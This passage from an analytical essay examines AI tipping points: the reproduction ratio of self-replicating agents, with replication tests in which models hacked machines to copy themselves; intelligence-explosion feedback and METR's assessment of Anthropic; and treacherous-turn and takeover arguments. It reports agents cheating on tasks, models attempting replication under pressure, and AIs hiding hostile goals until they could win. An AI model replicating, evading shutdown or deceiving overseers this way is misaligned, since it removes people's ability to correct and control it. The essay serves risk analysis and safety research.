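| 9% | 10% | 0.9 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 9.9% | 10% | 0.99 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 11% | 10% | 1.1 | no limit | 9% | 61% |
| 15% | 10% | 1.5 | no limit | 33% | 98% |
| 11% | 20% | 0.55 | 2.2 | 0% | 0% |

The threshold at R = 1 is real because it follows from the mathematics of reproduction, not an arbitrary choice. But outbreaks get larger before R reaches it. When R is below 1, a founder starts R copies on average, those start R² more, and so on, for an average total of 1/(1 − R) copies including the founder. The average outbreak is therefore two copies at R = 0.5, ten at R = 0.9, and a hundred at R = 0.99. Defenders who detected these outbreaks and counted the copies would have some warning before R reached 1.

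Growth just above the line can be slow. With replication at 11% a week and shutdown at 10%, the expected population grows by about 1% a week and takes 16 months to double. Ten copies become about 17 after a year, on average, compared with about six if replication is at 9%. That difference is modest, but if the rates hold, the first population is expected to keep growing and the second to die out.

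Speed and the number of initial copies could both make the crossing more abrupt. R does not measure speed. If the same percentages applied per hour instead of per week, R would still be 1.1, but the population would double every three days. The number of initial copies matters because, at R = 1.01, a single copy has a 1% chance of founding a lasting population, while a thousand independent copies are almost certain to found one. Raising R from 0.99 to 1.01 therefore has a small effect if one agent escapes but a very large one if a thousand do.

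### A threshold shared by agents and defenders

The last row of the table describes the same agents as the row for 11% replication and 10% shutdown, but the defenders now find and remove copies at twice the rate, so a population that could have grown forever dies out. Whether agents cross the R = 1 threshold therefore depends on their surroundings as well as on the agents themselves. Better security or a shortage of processors can move them back below it without any change to the agents.

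This is why the line doesn't correspond to a fixed task horizon. Suppose that setting up a new copy would take a human expert 40 hours, and that a copy can make 20 attempts before someone shuts it down. It then needs to succeed 5% of the time to replace itself. On Toby Ord's model, in which the risk of a fatal mistake is constant throughout a task, that takes a 50% horizon of about nine hours. If defenders are quick enough to allow only two attempts, the agent has to succeed half the time, and the horizon it needs rises to 40 hours.

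Similar arithmetic applies to agents that create other agents with permission. *Reachability, Not Observation* (2026) models a system in which each agent asks to start eight others and a supervisor approves some of the requests. The population stays contained only if the supervisor approves no more than one in eight, so refusing 86% of requests would not be enough. In simulations, the population never escaped when each agent started 0.9 others on average, but it reached 100,000 agents in 21% of runs when the average was 1.1. A cap on the total number of agents contains the population whatever the value of R.

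The 21% is more than double the 9% in the birth-death example, although R is 1.1 in both, because the number of copies each agent makes varies less under the supervisor. The supervisor refuses all eight requests from only 31% of agents, while defenders in the birth-death process catch 48% of copies before they replicate. So even a precise measurement of R wouldn't give the probability of an outbreak unless people also knew how unevenly copies reproduce.

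R can also depend on the size of the population. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model agents that break into computers to start more agents. If they work separately, the population grows when

κ × q > μ

where q is here the chance that an attempt succeeds, κ is the number of agents that a success adds and μ is the fraction of agents lost in the time an attempt takes. This is the condition R > 1 in other symbols. But if agents work together and larger groups succeed more often, R rises as the population grows. Below some critical size the population shrinks, and above it the population takes off, though no individual agent has become more capable. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found in the 1930s that goldfish survive longer in groups than alone.

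In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents together and finds that they succeed in 10% of attempts, but they would need 20% to keep their numbers up. This result could falsely reassure the laboratory, because if every doubling of the group reduces its failure rate by 2.4%, a group of more than 463 would grow. They point out that OpenAI's published results for teams of agents on cybersecurity tasks stop at 16 agents, whereas the company ran about 10,000 at once on a mathematical problem.

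The critical size depends heavily on the defences. In the same example, if defenders increased the rate of removal by a quarter, the agents would need a 25% success rate and the critical size would rise from 463 to about 2,900. If defenders doubled the rate of removal, it would be about 1.7 million. Crawley and Tanaka offer the model as a way to think about the problem, not as a forecast. It assumes that a large group is no easier to detect than a small one and never runs out of computers to take over. Both assumptions favour the agents, so the real threshold could be much higher, or there might be none.

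Copies may also differ from the original. *Evolutionary AI Control* (2026) considers agents whose descendants inherit their rules for reproducing and can change them. An evaluator then has to show that the limit on the population holds under every set of rules the descendants could reach, whatever order they reach them in. Measuring R for the first copy isn't enough, because natural selection would favour descendants that replicate faster or avoid shutdown longer.

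### What replication tests have found

In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University tested agents based on two freely available models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. They told each agent to replicate itself on the computer it was running on. The Llama agent produced a separate, working copy in five of ten trials, and the Qwen agent in nine of ten. OpenAI and Google had recently reported the lowest level of risk on such tests for generally more capable models.

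The result was real, but the title claimed too much. The agents had access to their own files and a computer with enough spare power for a second copy. They didn't have to earn anything, break into anything or avoid anyone. In another test an agent copied itself before a shutdown, but only because the researchers had added code telling it to. Air and colleagues similarly object that such experiments gave the agent access to the target machine from the start. Pan's group measured the chance of success when computing power was free and the shutdown rate was zero. Under those conditions almost any program that can copy itself has an R above one.

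The Fudan group's later paper, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), more clearly presents self-replication as an essential step within autonomous replication and adaptation, alongside others such as acquiring resources. According to Air and colleagues, a Qwen model less than half the size of the earlier one succeeded in 70% of trials, again with direct access to the target.

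The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, instead tested the steps separately. RepliBench, its 2025 set of evaluations, covers obtaining a model's weights, obtaining computing power, installing a copy and keeping it running. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that on 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by the summer of 2025. The strongest models were best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to install copies and keep them running.

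AISI still thought that models were unlikely to replicate in real conditions. The tasks were simplified, and an agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing. An agent with a 60% chance of success at each of four independent steps would complete all four only 13% of the time.

Air and colleagues, at the research group Palisade, supplied the missing test of the whole sequence in May 2026. An agent had to break into a second computer, install a working model there and get it to respond. The table gives the share of runs that succeeded, leaving out those in which the agent refused the task:

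| Model | Released | Runs without a refusal | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 85 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 36 | 33% |

The Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights, so they installed a copy of an open Qwen model instead. Their figures therefore measure skill at the task, not true self-replication. Agents running on Qwen models did copy themselves. The best of these models, which is small enough to run on a single high-end processor, succeeded in 33% of runs, and a larger one succeeded in 19%.

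Palisade also tested whether copies could make further copies. Given a single instruction, an agent spread through a chain of machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours 41 minutes, with no human help. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. The targets differed at each step, so the decline doesn't prove that copies were less capable than the agents that made them, but it shows why researchers need to measure R over several generations.

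These were easy targets. Each machine had one deliberate weakness, no security software, a suitable processor, and the login details the agent needed. The agent also had each machine's location. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* quotes Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School, who calls the result "more a worm with a planner attached, not consciousness scaling". A worm is a program that spreads by itself from computer to computer. His description is fair but not especially comforting, because the reproduction ratio doesn't depend on consciousness.

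A rough calculation shows that the success rate on a prepared target can't be the main limit on replication. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, and Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder. At one attempt an hour, a copy could make 240 attempts in that time. Even with the 6% success rate of the weakest successful model, R would be about 14, and real agents are clearly not spreading like that. The Palisade team thinks the bottleneck is finding machines that are reachable, vulnerable and powerful enough to run a model. Owners would probably also notice an intruder sooner than usual if it occupied their most expensive processors. R in the real world therefore depends mostly on quantities that no laboratory test has measured.

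The tests also leave open whether agents would replicate without being told to. AISI found no evidence of models attempting this spontaneously, but Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the tested models tried to replicate when under operational pressure and with access to a computer cluster. A task that goes better with more computing power is enough reason for an agent to replicate, even if it has no fear of death. As 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains, developers train models to pursue solutions aggressively, and METR found that agents routinely tried to cheat on its hardest tasks. An agent would also need no motive of its own if a criminal deliberately released it to replicate.

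### Can agents earn their keep?

An agent that steals computing power doesn't have to pay for it, but is more likely to be shut down because the theft gives the victim a reason to do so. Nobody has that reason if the agent rents its computers honestly, but its ability to replicate then depends on its income.

Hardware for small models is cheap to rent. Air and colleagues estimate that a processor that can run their best Qwen agent rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $170 to $340 a week. The larger Qwen model costs $5 to $8 an hour, or up to about $1,340 a week.

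Suppose an agent pays $336 a week for its computer and earns $370. It saves $34 a week, so after about ten weeks it can pay for a second copy's first week, and from then on the second copy supports itself. The agent therefore replicates at a rate of about 10% a week. If people shut down 10% of copies a week, R is about one. If the agent earned only $336, it would break even but never replicate, and would eventually disappear. For a population that lives on its earnings, profit margin therefore matters more than ability, and the margin depends on customers, competitors and the price of processors.

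As a population of self-sustaining agents grew, each agent would earn less, because copies of the same agent have the same skills and would compete for the same jobs. Growth would slow and might stop well before the population became dangerous, unless the copies found new kinds of work or turned to crime.

There is much less evidence about whether agents can earn money than about whether they can copy themselves. The models that AISI tested did relatively well on simplified versions of the steps needed to obtain money, but completing such a step doesn't show that an agent can get customers. RepliBench scores its tasks separately, and the Fudan and Palisade tests involved no income. None of the three shows whether an agent could cover its costs for months while handling client complaints and price increases from providers. Agents also perform worst, relative to their measured horizons, on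 long, messy work of this kind. The replication results therefore don't establish that self-sustaining agents already exist.

### Amodei's botnet warning

The subject reached a much wider public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower development of AI. One of his two main reasons was an attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" and potentially cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A botnet is a network of hijacked devices under someone else's control. The 6 to 12 months run from March to September 2027, so it is too early to tell whether he was right.

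TechSpot's *Anthropic CEO warns AI botnet swarms could soon take over the internet* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman backed a slowdown. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Rod Trent (2026) dismissed the essay as marketing by a company that has always sold itself on existential risk. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to examine the claim, but it doesn't make the claim false.

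Security professionals cited in the Axios article *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) disagreed about how realistic the threat is. Rahul Madduluri of Doppel said that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, since they would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers. Numa Dhamani of iVerify considered a takeover of the whole internet nearly impossible because it consists of so many different networks and technologies, and asked what "take over" would mean in practice. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea far-fetched and said nobody had shown how it would get from concept to reality.

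Madduluri and Dhamani could both be right. Amodei warns about damage and about control of the entire internet, and the damage could occur without anything close to complete control.

Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, raised the most useful objection. An ordinary botnet costs its operator very little to run, but an AI swarm needs models and computing power, a dependence Lee called "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". The provider of a commercial model can monitor the agents and cut them off, and even if they use an open model, somebody has to pay for the computers.

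Lee's leash depends on the provider's ability to block a model and on the cost of running it. The birth-death model assumes that defenders catch copies one at a time, but a provider that blocks a commercial model can stop every copy at once, however high R has been. With open models, only the cost remains. It can slow growth but can't stop it all at once, and it does little to restrain agents that steal their computing power. The worrying case is therefore an open model that is good enough to spread, which need not be the most capable model.

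Ordinary botnets also show that an R above one is neither new nor automatically catastrophic. The Mirai malware of 2016 infected more than 65,000 devices on its first day and more than 600,000 at its peak, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026). In March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices. Most of these devices were cameras, video recorders and routers, which are far too weak to run a large model, so the size of past botnets is a poor guide to how many agents could spread. Mirai reproduced extremely well but could not plan or invent a new approach when defenders responded. A population of agents might do both, which is why Kinniment and Sato's group included adaptation in the definition.

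Even a large population of agents wouldn't by itself mean a permanent loss of control. Suppose it had reached 600,000 copies, with 11% replicating each week, when defenders managed to raise the weekly shutdown rate to 20%. The population would then shrink by about 9% a week, reaching the last copy in nearly three years. If the defenders had acted when there were only ten copies, it would have taken about six months. Once R exceeds 1, delay lengthens the time needed to shut the agents down, but the loss of control becomes permanent only if they can keep the shutdown rate from ever exceeding their replication rate.

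## Does automating AI research have a tipping point?

Agents can also multiply without escaping. A company that makes its AI software more efficient can run more agents on the same computers, and if those agents do AI research, they can make the software more efficient again. The British mathematician I. J. Good described such an "intelligence explosion" in 1959. Whether the process speeds up or slows down depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

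### A model of the feedback

Researchers summarise the strength of this feedback with r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Software efficiency is how much useful work the software gets out of a fixed amount of computing power. r is a different quantity from the reproduction ratio R, but it also has a critical value of 1.

Suppose AI does all the research and computing power stays fixed. Each doubling of efficiency then doubles the amount of research that gets done per month. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling also takes 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the one before. The time it takes is therefore multiplied by

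2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.2, each doubling needs about 1.78 times as much effort as the last and takes 0.89 times as long. If r is 0.8, it needs 2.38 times as much effort and takes 1.19 times as long. The table shows what happens over ten doublings, which make the software about a thousand times as efficient, if the first takes three months:

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
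|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 128 years | 256 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 14 months | 6 years |
| 0.99 | 1.007 | 3.2 months | 31 months |
| 1.01 | 0.993 | 2.8 months | 29 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 1 month | 19 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 4 days | 10 months |

When r is above 1, each doubling of efficiency takes less time than the last, and the formula gives infinite efficiency on a finite date (after a little over two years if r is 1.2). Some physical limit would stop this first. When r is below 1, progress keeps slowing. So r = 1 is a true tipping point, but values just above and below it give nearly the same results for years.

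Fixed computing power is an artificial assumption. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, says that computing power is tripling every year. If it keeps growing exponentially and r is below 1, software efficiency eventually doubles r/(1 − r) times for each doubling of computing power. That is once at r = 0.5, four times at r = 0.8 and nine times at r = 0.9. At the current growth rate and an r of 0.8, software efficiency would eventually double about every eight weeks. An AI company could therefore stay below the tipping point and still progress far faster than any company does today.

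### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast a kind of software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew. *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, from the research group Epoch AI, summarises estimates that Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues there made for several kinds of software, including chess programs. They estimated that r was about 1.4 for computer vision, so each doubling in the number of researchers came with about 1.4 doublings in training efficiency.

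Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used a similar method in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* They compared recent software progress in several areas of machine learning with growth in the number of human researchers, and concluded that r is probably above 1. They also distinguished faster progress from accelerating progress. Automating research would make progress much faster than today's because AI could supply far more labour than people can, but r determines only whether progress would then keep accelerating.

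The other reviews of this evidence are more cautious. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, calls the work by Erdil and colleagues the most detailed study so far, but finds the evidence for an explosion inconclusive. It recommends preparing for one anyway. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Much of the probability lies above 1, but the ranges also include values below it, and the data on research effort and results are poor.

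These estimates may also be too high for the situation the model describes. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that they come from years in which computing power grew rapidly. Some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers train with a lot of computing power than when they train with little. With computing power fixed, r would therefore be lower than the historical data suggest. The estimates also measure how efficiently developers train models, while the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on how efficiently it runs finished models. Nobody knows how close the values of r are for training and for running.

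### What could hold the loop back

AI systems that do research need computing power both to come up with ideas and to test them. A million of them waiting for the same experiment to finish would not get the result any sooner than ten would.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes this objection precise using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of computing power caps effective research effort, however much labour AI provides. An explosion would then require returns so high that even a constant number of human researchers could produce one. If σ is 1 or more, there is no cap and an explosion is possible.

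If labour and computing power are equally important, ten times as much labour raises research effort by a factor of 3.2 when σ = 1, but only 1.8 when σ = 0.5. Adding still more labour raises research effort without limit when σ = 1, but never to more than twice its original level when σ = 0.5.

AI researchers might find ways around the ceiling. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* suggests extrapolating better from small experiments, making experiments more efficient and working on methods that need less computing power. Some progress might need no experiments. But economists have tested models of this kind only against growth of a few percent a year, so the models may be unreliable for a process hundreds of times faster.

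People could be a bottleneck too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) drops the assumption that AI already does all the research, and finds that an explosion then requires two things. Software efficiency must improve fast enough to outpace diminishing returns, which is the condition that estimates of r address. AI must also become able to do the tasks that still require people, and soon enough that those tasks don't hold back the rest of the research. The weaker of these two processes determines r, so if the first alone would give an r of 1.2 and the second an r of 0.8, the true value is 0.8 and there is no explosion.

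### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence of how far this feedback has progressed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on it for eleven weeks. METR studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR runs on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but that AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

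METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

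That interval understates the uncertainty, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data. It fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny attributes the lower estimate either to Anthropic's earlier scores being too low or to its models being less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025, but METR guesses that AI now accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without people, though some researchers described "signs of life". So the feedback still depends on human researchers, and the fixed-compute model with fully automated research does not yet apply.

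Outsiders can't check the 80%, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help its competitors develop AI faster. The redactions cover estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, which are close to what an outsider would need to estimate r or σ. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, writes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check this important finding either.

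### From a doubled pace to tenfold researchers

In November, Cotra calculated that if METR is right, AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers work about ten times as fast. She reached this figure in three steps, without having worked on the assessment or seen the redacted evidence.

The first step assumes that an AI model's capabilities depend on its training compute multiplied by the efficiency of its software, and that AI has sped up progress only in software. If compute and software each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, doubling the total from two to four requires software to contribute three, because compute still contributes one. Cotra estimates that software progress would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens the range to between 2 and 3 because METR's estimates are uncertain.

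Next, she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally to software progress, and that σ is 1. Progress is then proportional to the square root of labour, so labour has to rise by the square of the acceleration, or 4 to 9 times.

The last step allows for diminishing returns. After several months of faster progress, researchers have used up more of the easy ideas and need even more help to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about ten, but says that much higher or lower values are plausible. A tenfold speed-up is as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. That is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because larger teams spend more of their time coordinating.

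The answer is very sensitive to METR's estimate. The table repeats the first two steps for different values, assuming that computing power and software used to contribute equally and that AI caused all of the acceleration:

| Overall acceleration | Required acceleration in software | Required speed-up of labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 25 |

If AI caused only 80% of a doubling, the required speed-up would be just under sevenfold. METR's range therefore runs from making researchers between two and three times as fast to making them 25 times as fast, even before the adjustment for diminishing returns.

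The result also depends on σ. If σ were 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double software progress, so overall progress could be at most 1.5 times as fast. If AI labour has doubled Anthropic's pace, computing power can't be such a tight bottleneck, unless AI has also reduced the computing power that experiments need. But 1.5 is within METR's range, so the assessment doesn't rule out a tight bottleneck.

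In July, Kwa estimated how much AI raises researchers' productivity, using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and the new code is as useful as the old, researchers are about 2.8 times as productive. The result barely changes if coding and other work are easier or harder to substitute for each other than he assumes. Kwa's central estimate is lower, about 2.5, because AI may write longer code or code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. He assumed that AI helps only with coding, so the estimate would be too low if it also helps with other work.

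Kwa also guessed that researchers would need to be only about 3.5 times as fast to double overall progress, compared with Cotra's ten. His calculation resembles her second step, and gives labour slightly more weight than computing power. Most of the gap comes from her first and third steps, which cover how much of AI progress is due to software and how quickly ideas run out.

Cotra notes that her figure is close to the roughly twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic's staff informally report. Those reports are weak support, since people are bad at judging how much AI helps them. In a METR survey from May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, and METR (2026) gave reasons to doubt even those figures. Kwa recalls an earlier experiment in which software developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them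 about 20% slower. Those developers had little experience with AI, unlike Anthropic's staff. Still, in April the safety research group Redwood Research considered even a fourfold speed-up at Anthropic very unlikely in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*.

### Other explanations for the same data

The acceleration could be a single jump that looks like a faster trend. Anthropic's Mythos models were much stronger than its earlier ones, and a line drawn through a sudden improvement looks steeper even if progress is equally fast before and after it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic's public models fit this explanation, but says the scores of its unreleased models do not.

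A jump combined with a smaller acceleration fits better. The forum user dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos and found that progress afterwards was 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast as before. dprkay tentatively thinks the pace has doubled only recently and was about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026. That would make AI's average effect over the year smaller than Cotra assumed, but the recent trend steeper.

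Anthropic's acceleration could also have come from a better training method rather than from AI agents doing research. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2024, when it began using reinforcement learning on a large scale to train models to reason through problems. Agents were then too weak to explain the change. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), the blogger nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic's acceleration is the same improvement arriving a year later. The industry as a whole has not sped up twice, since each company accelerated once, by about the same amount, and Anthropic's acceleration let it catch up.

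This fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers and its view that other factors contributed in late 2025. It doesn't explain why METR thinks AI is responsible for most of the extra speed now, but METR's reasons for that view are redacted. The next year of data should help decide between the explanations. Progress should continue at about the new pace if a new training method caused the acceleration, but the pace should keep rising as the models improve if AI is speeding up its own development.

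The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers. METR says the link between these scores and broader abilities is uncertain, and agents still do poorly on research tasks that depend on judgment, such as designing useful tests of AI. According to Kwa, Anthropic said in April that AI was speeding up engineering much more than research judgment. If people still have to judge which experiments are worth running, that human-only task could keep r below 1 even if everything else became very fast.

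### A gradual acceleration and a hidden tipping point

AI research accelerates by degrees, and nothing special happens when its pace doubles. Anthropic chose that round number for its safety policy and may already have reached it. The harm from acceleration is gradual too. At twice the old pace, a company has six months to find and fix problems it would once have had a year for, and at three times the pace it has four months. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's analysis of this risk for overlooking the possibility of large acceleration well before AI research was fully automated.

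Progress speeds up when AI begins to do part of the research, whatever the value of r, and growing computing power speeds it up further. METR's doubling is therefore not evidence that r is above 1. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it compounds for long depends on r and on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks, and we can't infer either from one year of faster progress.

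The value of r is also unlikely to stay constant. It could be above 1 while easy improvements are plentiful and fall below 1 as they run out, so an explosion would start and then stop by itself. The danger would depend on how much had changed before it stopped, not only on whether r had ever exceeded 1.

Even after full automation, people would need time to find out whether r was above or below 1. If the first doubling of efficiency took three months, the second would take 2.7 months with r at 1.2 and 3.6 months with r at 0.8. Measurements as uncertain as METR's could easily miss that difference. The difference would be obvious by the fifth doubling, which would take 1.9 months with the higher r and six months with the lower, but the software would by then be 32 times as efficient as at the start.

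## Is there a point after which an attempted takeover would succeed?

People can recover from multiplying agents and accelerating research as long as they can still shut the agents down or stop the research. The most serious form of the threshold view concerns the moment when they lose that ability. After that, they can no longer stop a misbehaving AI system, study it and repair it, so they cannot recover from the first serious failure.

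### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, part of which appears online as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, describes how people might pass such a point. In his story, as software improves, driverless cars crash less often and military robots cause less collateral damage. People conclude from good data that smarter AI is safer AI. Researchers then test a much more general system in a closed environment, where it behaves better the more intelligent they make it, so they let it out. But the system cooperates only while it is weak, and once it is strong enough, it strikes without warning. Bostrom calls this a treacherous turn.

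The AI need not have plotted from the start. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time, the best way is to give helpful answers and earn money. Then the AI becomes intelligent enough to work out that electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would be more reliable. It goes ahead if nobody can stop it. Otherwise, it hides the idea until nobody can. Its goal never changed, and nobody watching its earlier behaviour would have seen anything wrong.

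A simple model shows how a gradual rise in power could cause a sudden change in behaviour. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover at 1, a failed one at 0, and continued cooperation at u. It will attempt a takeover once its chance of success exceeds u. If u is 0.5, the AI cooperates while its chance rises from 1% to 49%, then attempts a takeover just above 50%.

In this model, the first attempt fails with probability 1 − u regardless of how fast AI progresses, so u also determines how much warning people are likely to get. An AI with a u of 0.1 makes its attempt early and fails nine times in ten, while one with a u of 0.95 waits until it is almost certain to win. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon has less to gain from waiting, and one that overestimates its own strength may also move too early.

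### Before and after

Yudkowsky and Soares base their argument on this kind of change. In *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to their book, they argue that developers have to align an AI (give it goals compatible with human survival) before it is powerful enough to kill everyone, and that the alignment must still hold once it is. The same applies to a group of AIs that could do so together.

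The argument has three premises. Nobody can safely test what an AI would do with a real chance to take over, because a failed test would kill the testers. An AI that behaves well without that chance may stop behaving well once it has one. People may not notice when the chance arises, since an AI with hostile goals would have a reason to hide how capable it had become.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second premise with Bob, a colleague you are considering making dictator of your country. You could first make him mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. But the townspeople could still beat him up and deny him the job, so good conduct there would be poor evidence of what he would do with an army.

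Developers could try to trick an AI into believing that it had a real opportunity to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this works only on an AI dumb enough to fall for it, and that being told about a weapon is different from having built one. A good theory of how AI minds work might let people predict what the AI would do with a real opportunity, but they would be relying on the theory in conditions where they had never tested it. Newton's physics made very accurate predictions for centuries, yet engineers who used it to send cargo between the stars at close to the speed of light would miss their target. Their only warnings would have been small anomalies, such as one in Mercury's orbit.

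The first premise is close to true by definition. The second is harder to assess, because "may not continue" could mean anything from a remote possibility to a near certainty. One commenter on *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* points out that a machine built in America usually works in Australia. New conditions matter only if they differ in a way that affects the result, but a real chance of taking power could plausibly be such a difference.

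In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, John Danaher compares Bostrom's distrust of testing to a defence of belief in God. Sceptical theists hold that people can't conclude that suffering is pointless just because it seems so, since God may have reasons beyond human understanding. Bostrom similarly argues that people can't conclude that an AI is benevolent just because it seems so. Danaher, who is sympathetic to worries about AI, says this reasoning could either reduce Bostrom's position to absurdity or give people an even stronger reason to accept it.

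How much good behaviour tells us about an AI depends on how often a hostile one would slip. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a system is secretly hostile, and a hostile system would give itself away in 1% of tests. After 500 clean, independent tests, the chance that it is hostile falls to about 0.2%. If it would slip only once in 10,000 tests, the same clean record lowers the chance only to 19%. A million clean tests would still be very reassuring, since a hostile system would slip about 100 times on average in that many. But if the AI misbehaves only when it can really win, tests before that point give no evidence about whether it is hostile. Testing is therefore not worthless in general, which Danaher fears Bostrom's argument implies, but it helps only if bad intentions show up in small ways first.

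### Does the argument need a sudden jump?

Several reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares have criticized the sharp division between before and after. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible*, argues that humanity is limited to one try only if there is a radical break between the AI people can study now and the AI that could kill them. She thinks people get more than one try if progress is continuous, even if it is fast. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, and Collier notes that it has spent plenty of time there. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also finds no clear reason to expect a "clean break" between AI weak enough to study safely and AI past the point of no return.

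*Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to Collier's review, compares the situation to an asteroid that astronomers have detected late. Existing spacecraft and decades of experience would help people deflect it, but they would have only one attempt, because failure would be global and irreversible. This would be true even if the asteroid were similar to things people had dealt with before.

The reply is right that a point of no return doesn't require a jump. Suppose a rowing boat is drifting towards a waterfall, and the current strengthens smoothly from one kilometre an hour to ten at the edge. Someone who can row at five kilometres an hour can't escape once the boat passes the place where the current reaches five, although nothing in the water marks that place. A stronger rower could still escape from there, so the point of no return depends on the rower's strength as well as the current.

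Continuity matters more for what people can learn before a takeover attempt could succeed. If the last AI that people can safely study closely resembles the first one that could defeat them, methods that work on the earlier system have a fair chance of working on the later one. *Sharp left turn discourse* raises the possibility that the two systems won't be alike, because someone will start a new training run with a better learning method. But that is a specific prediction about how developers will build AI, and it doesn't follow from there being a point after which a takeover would succeed.

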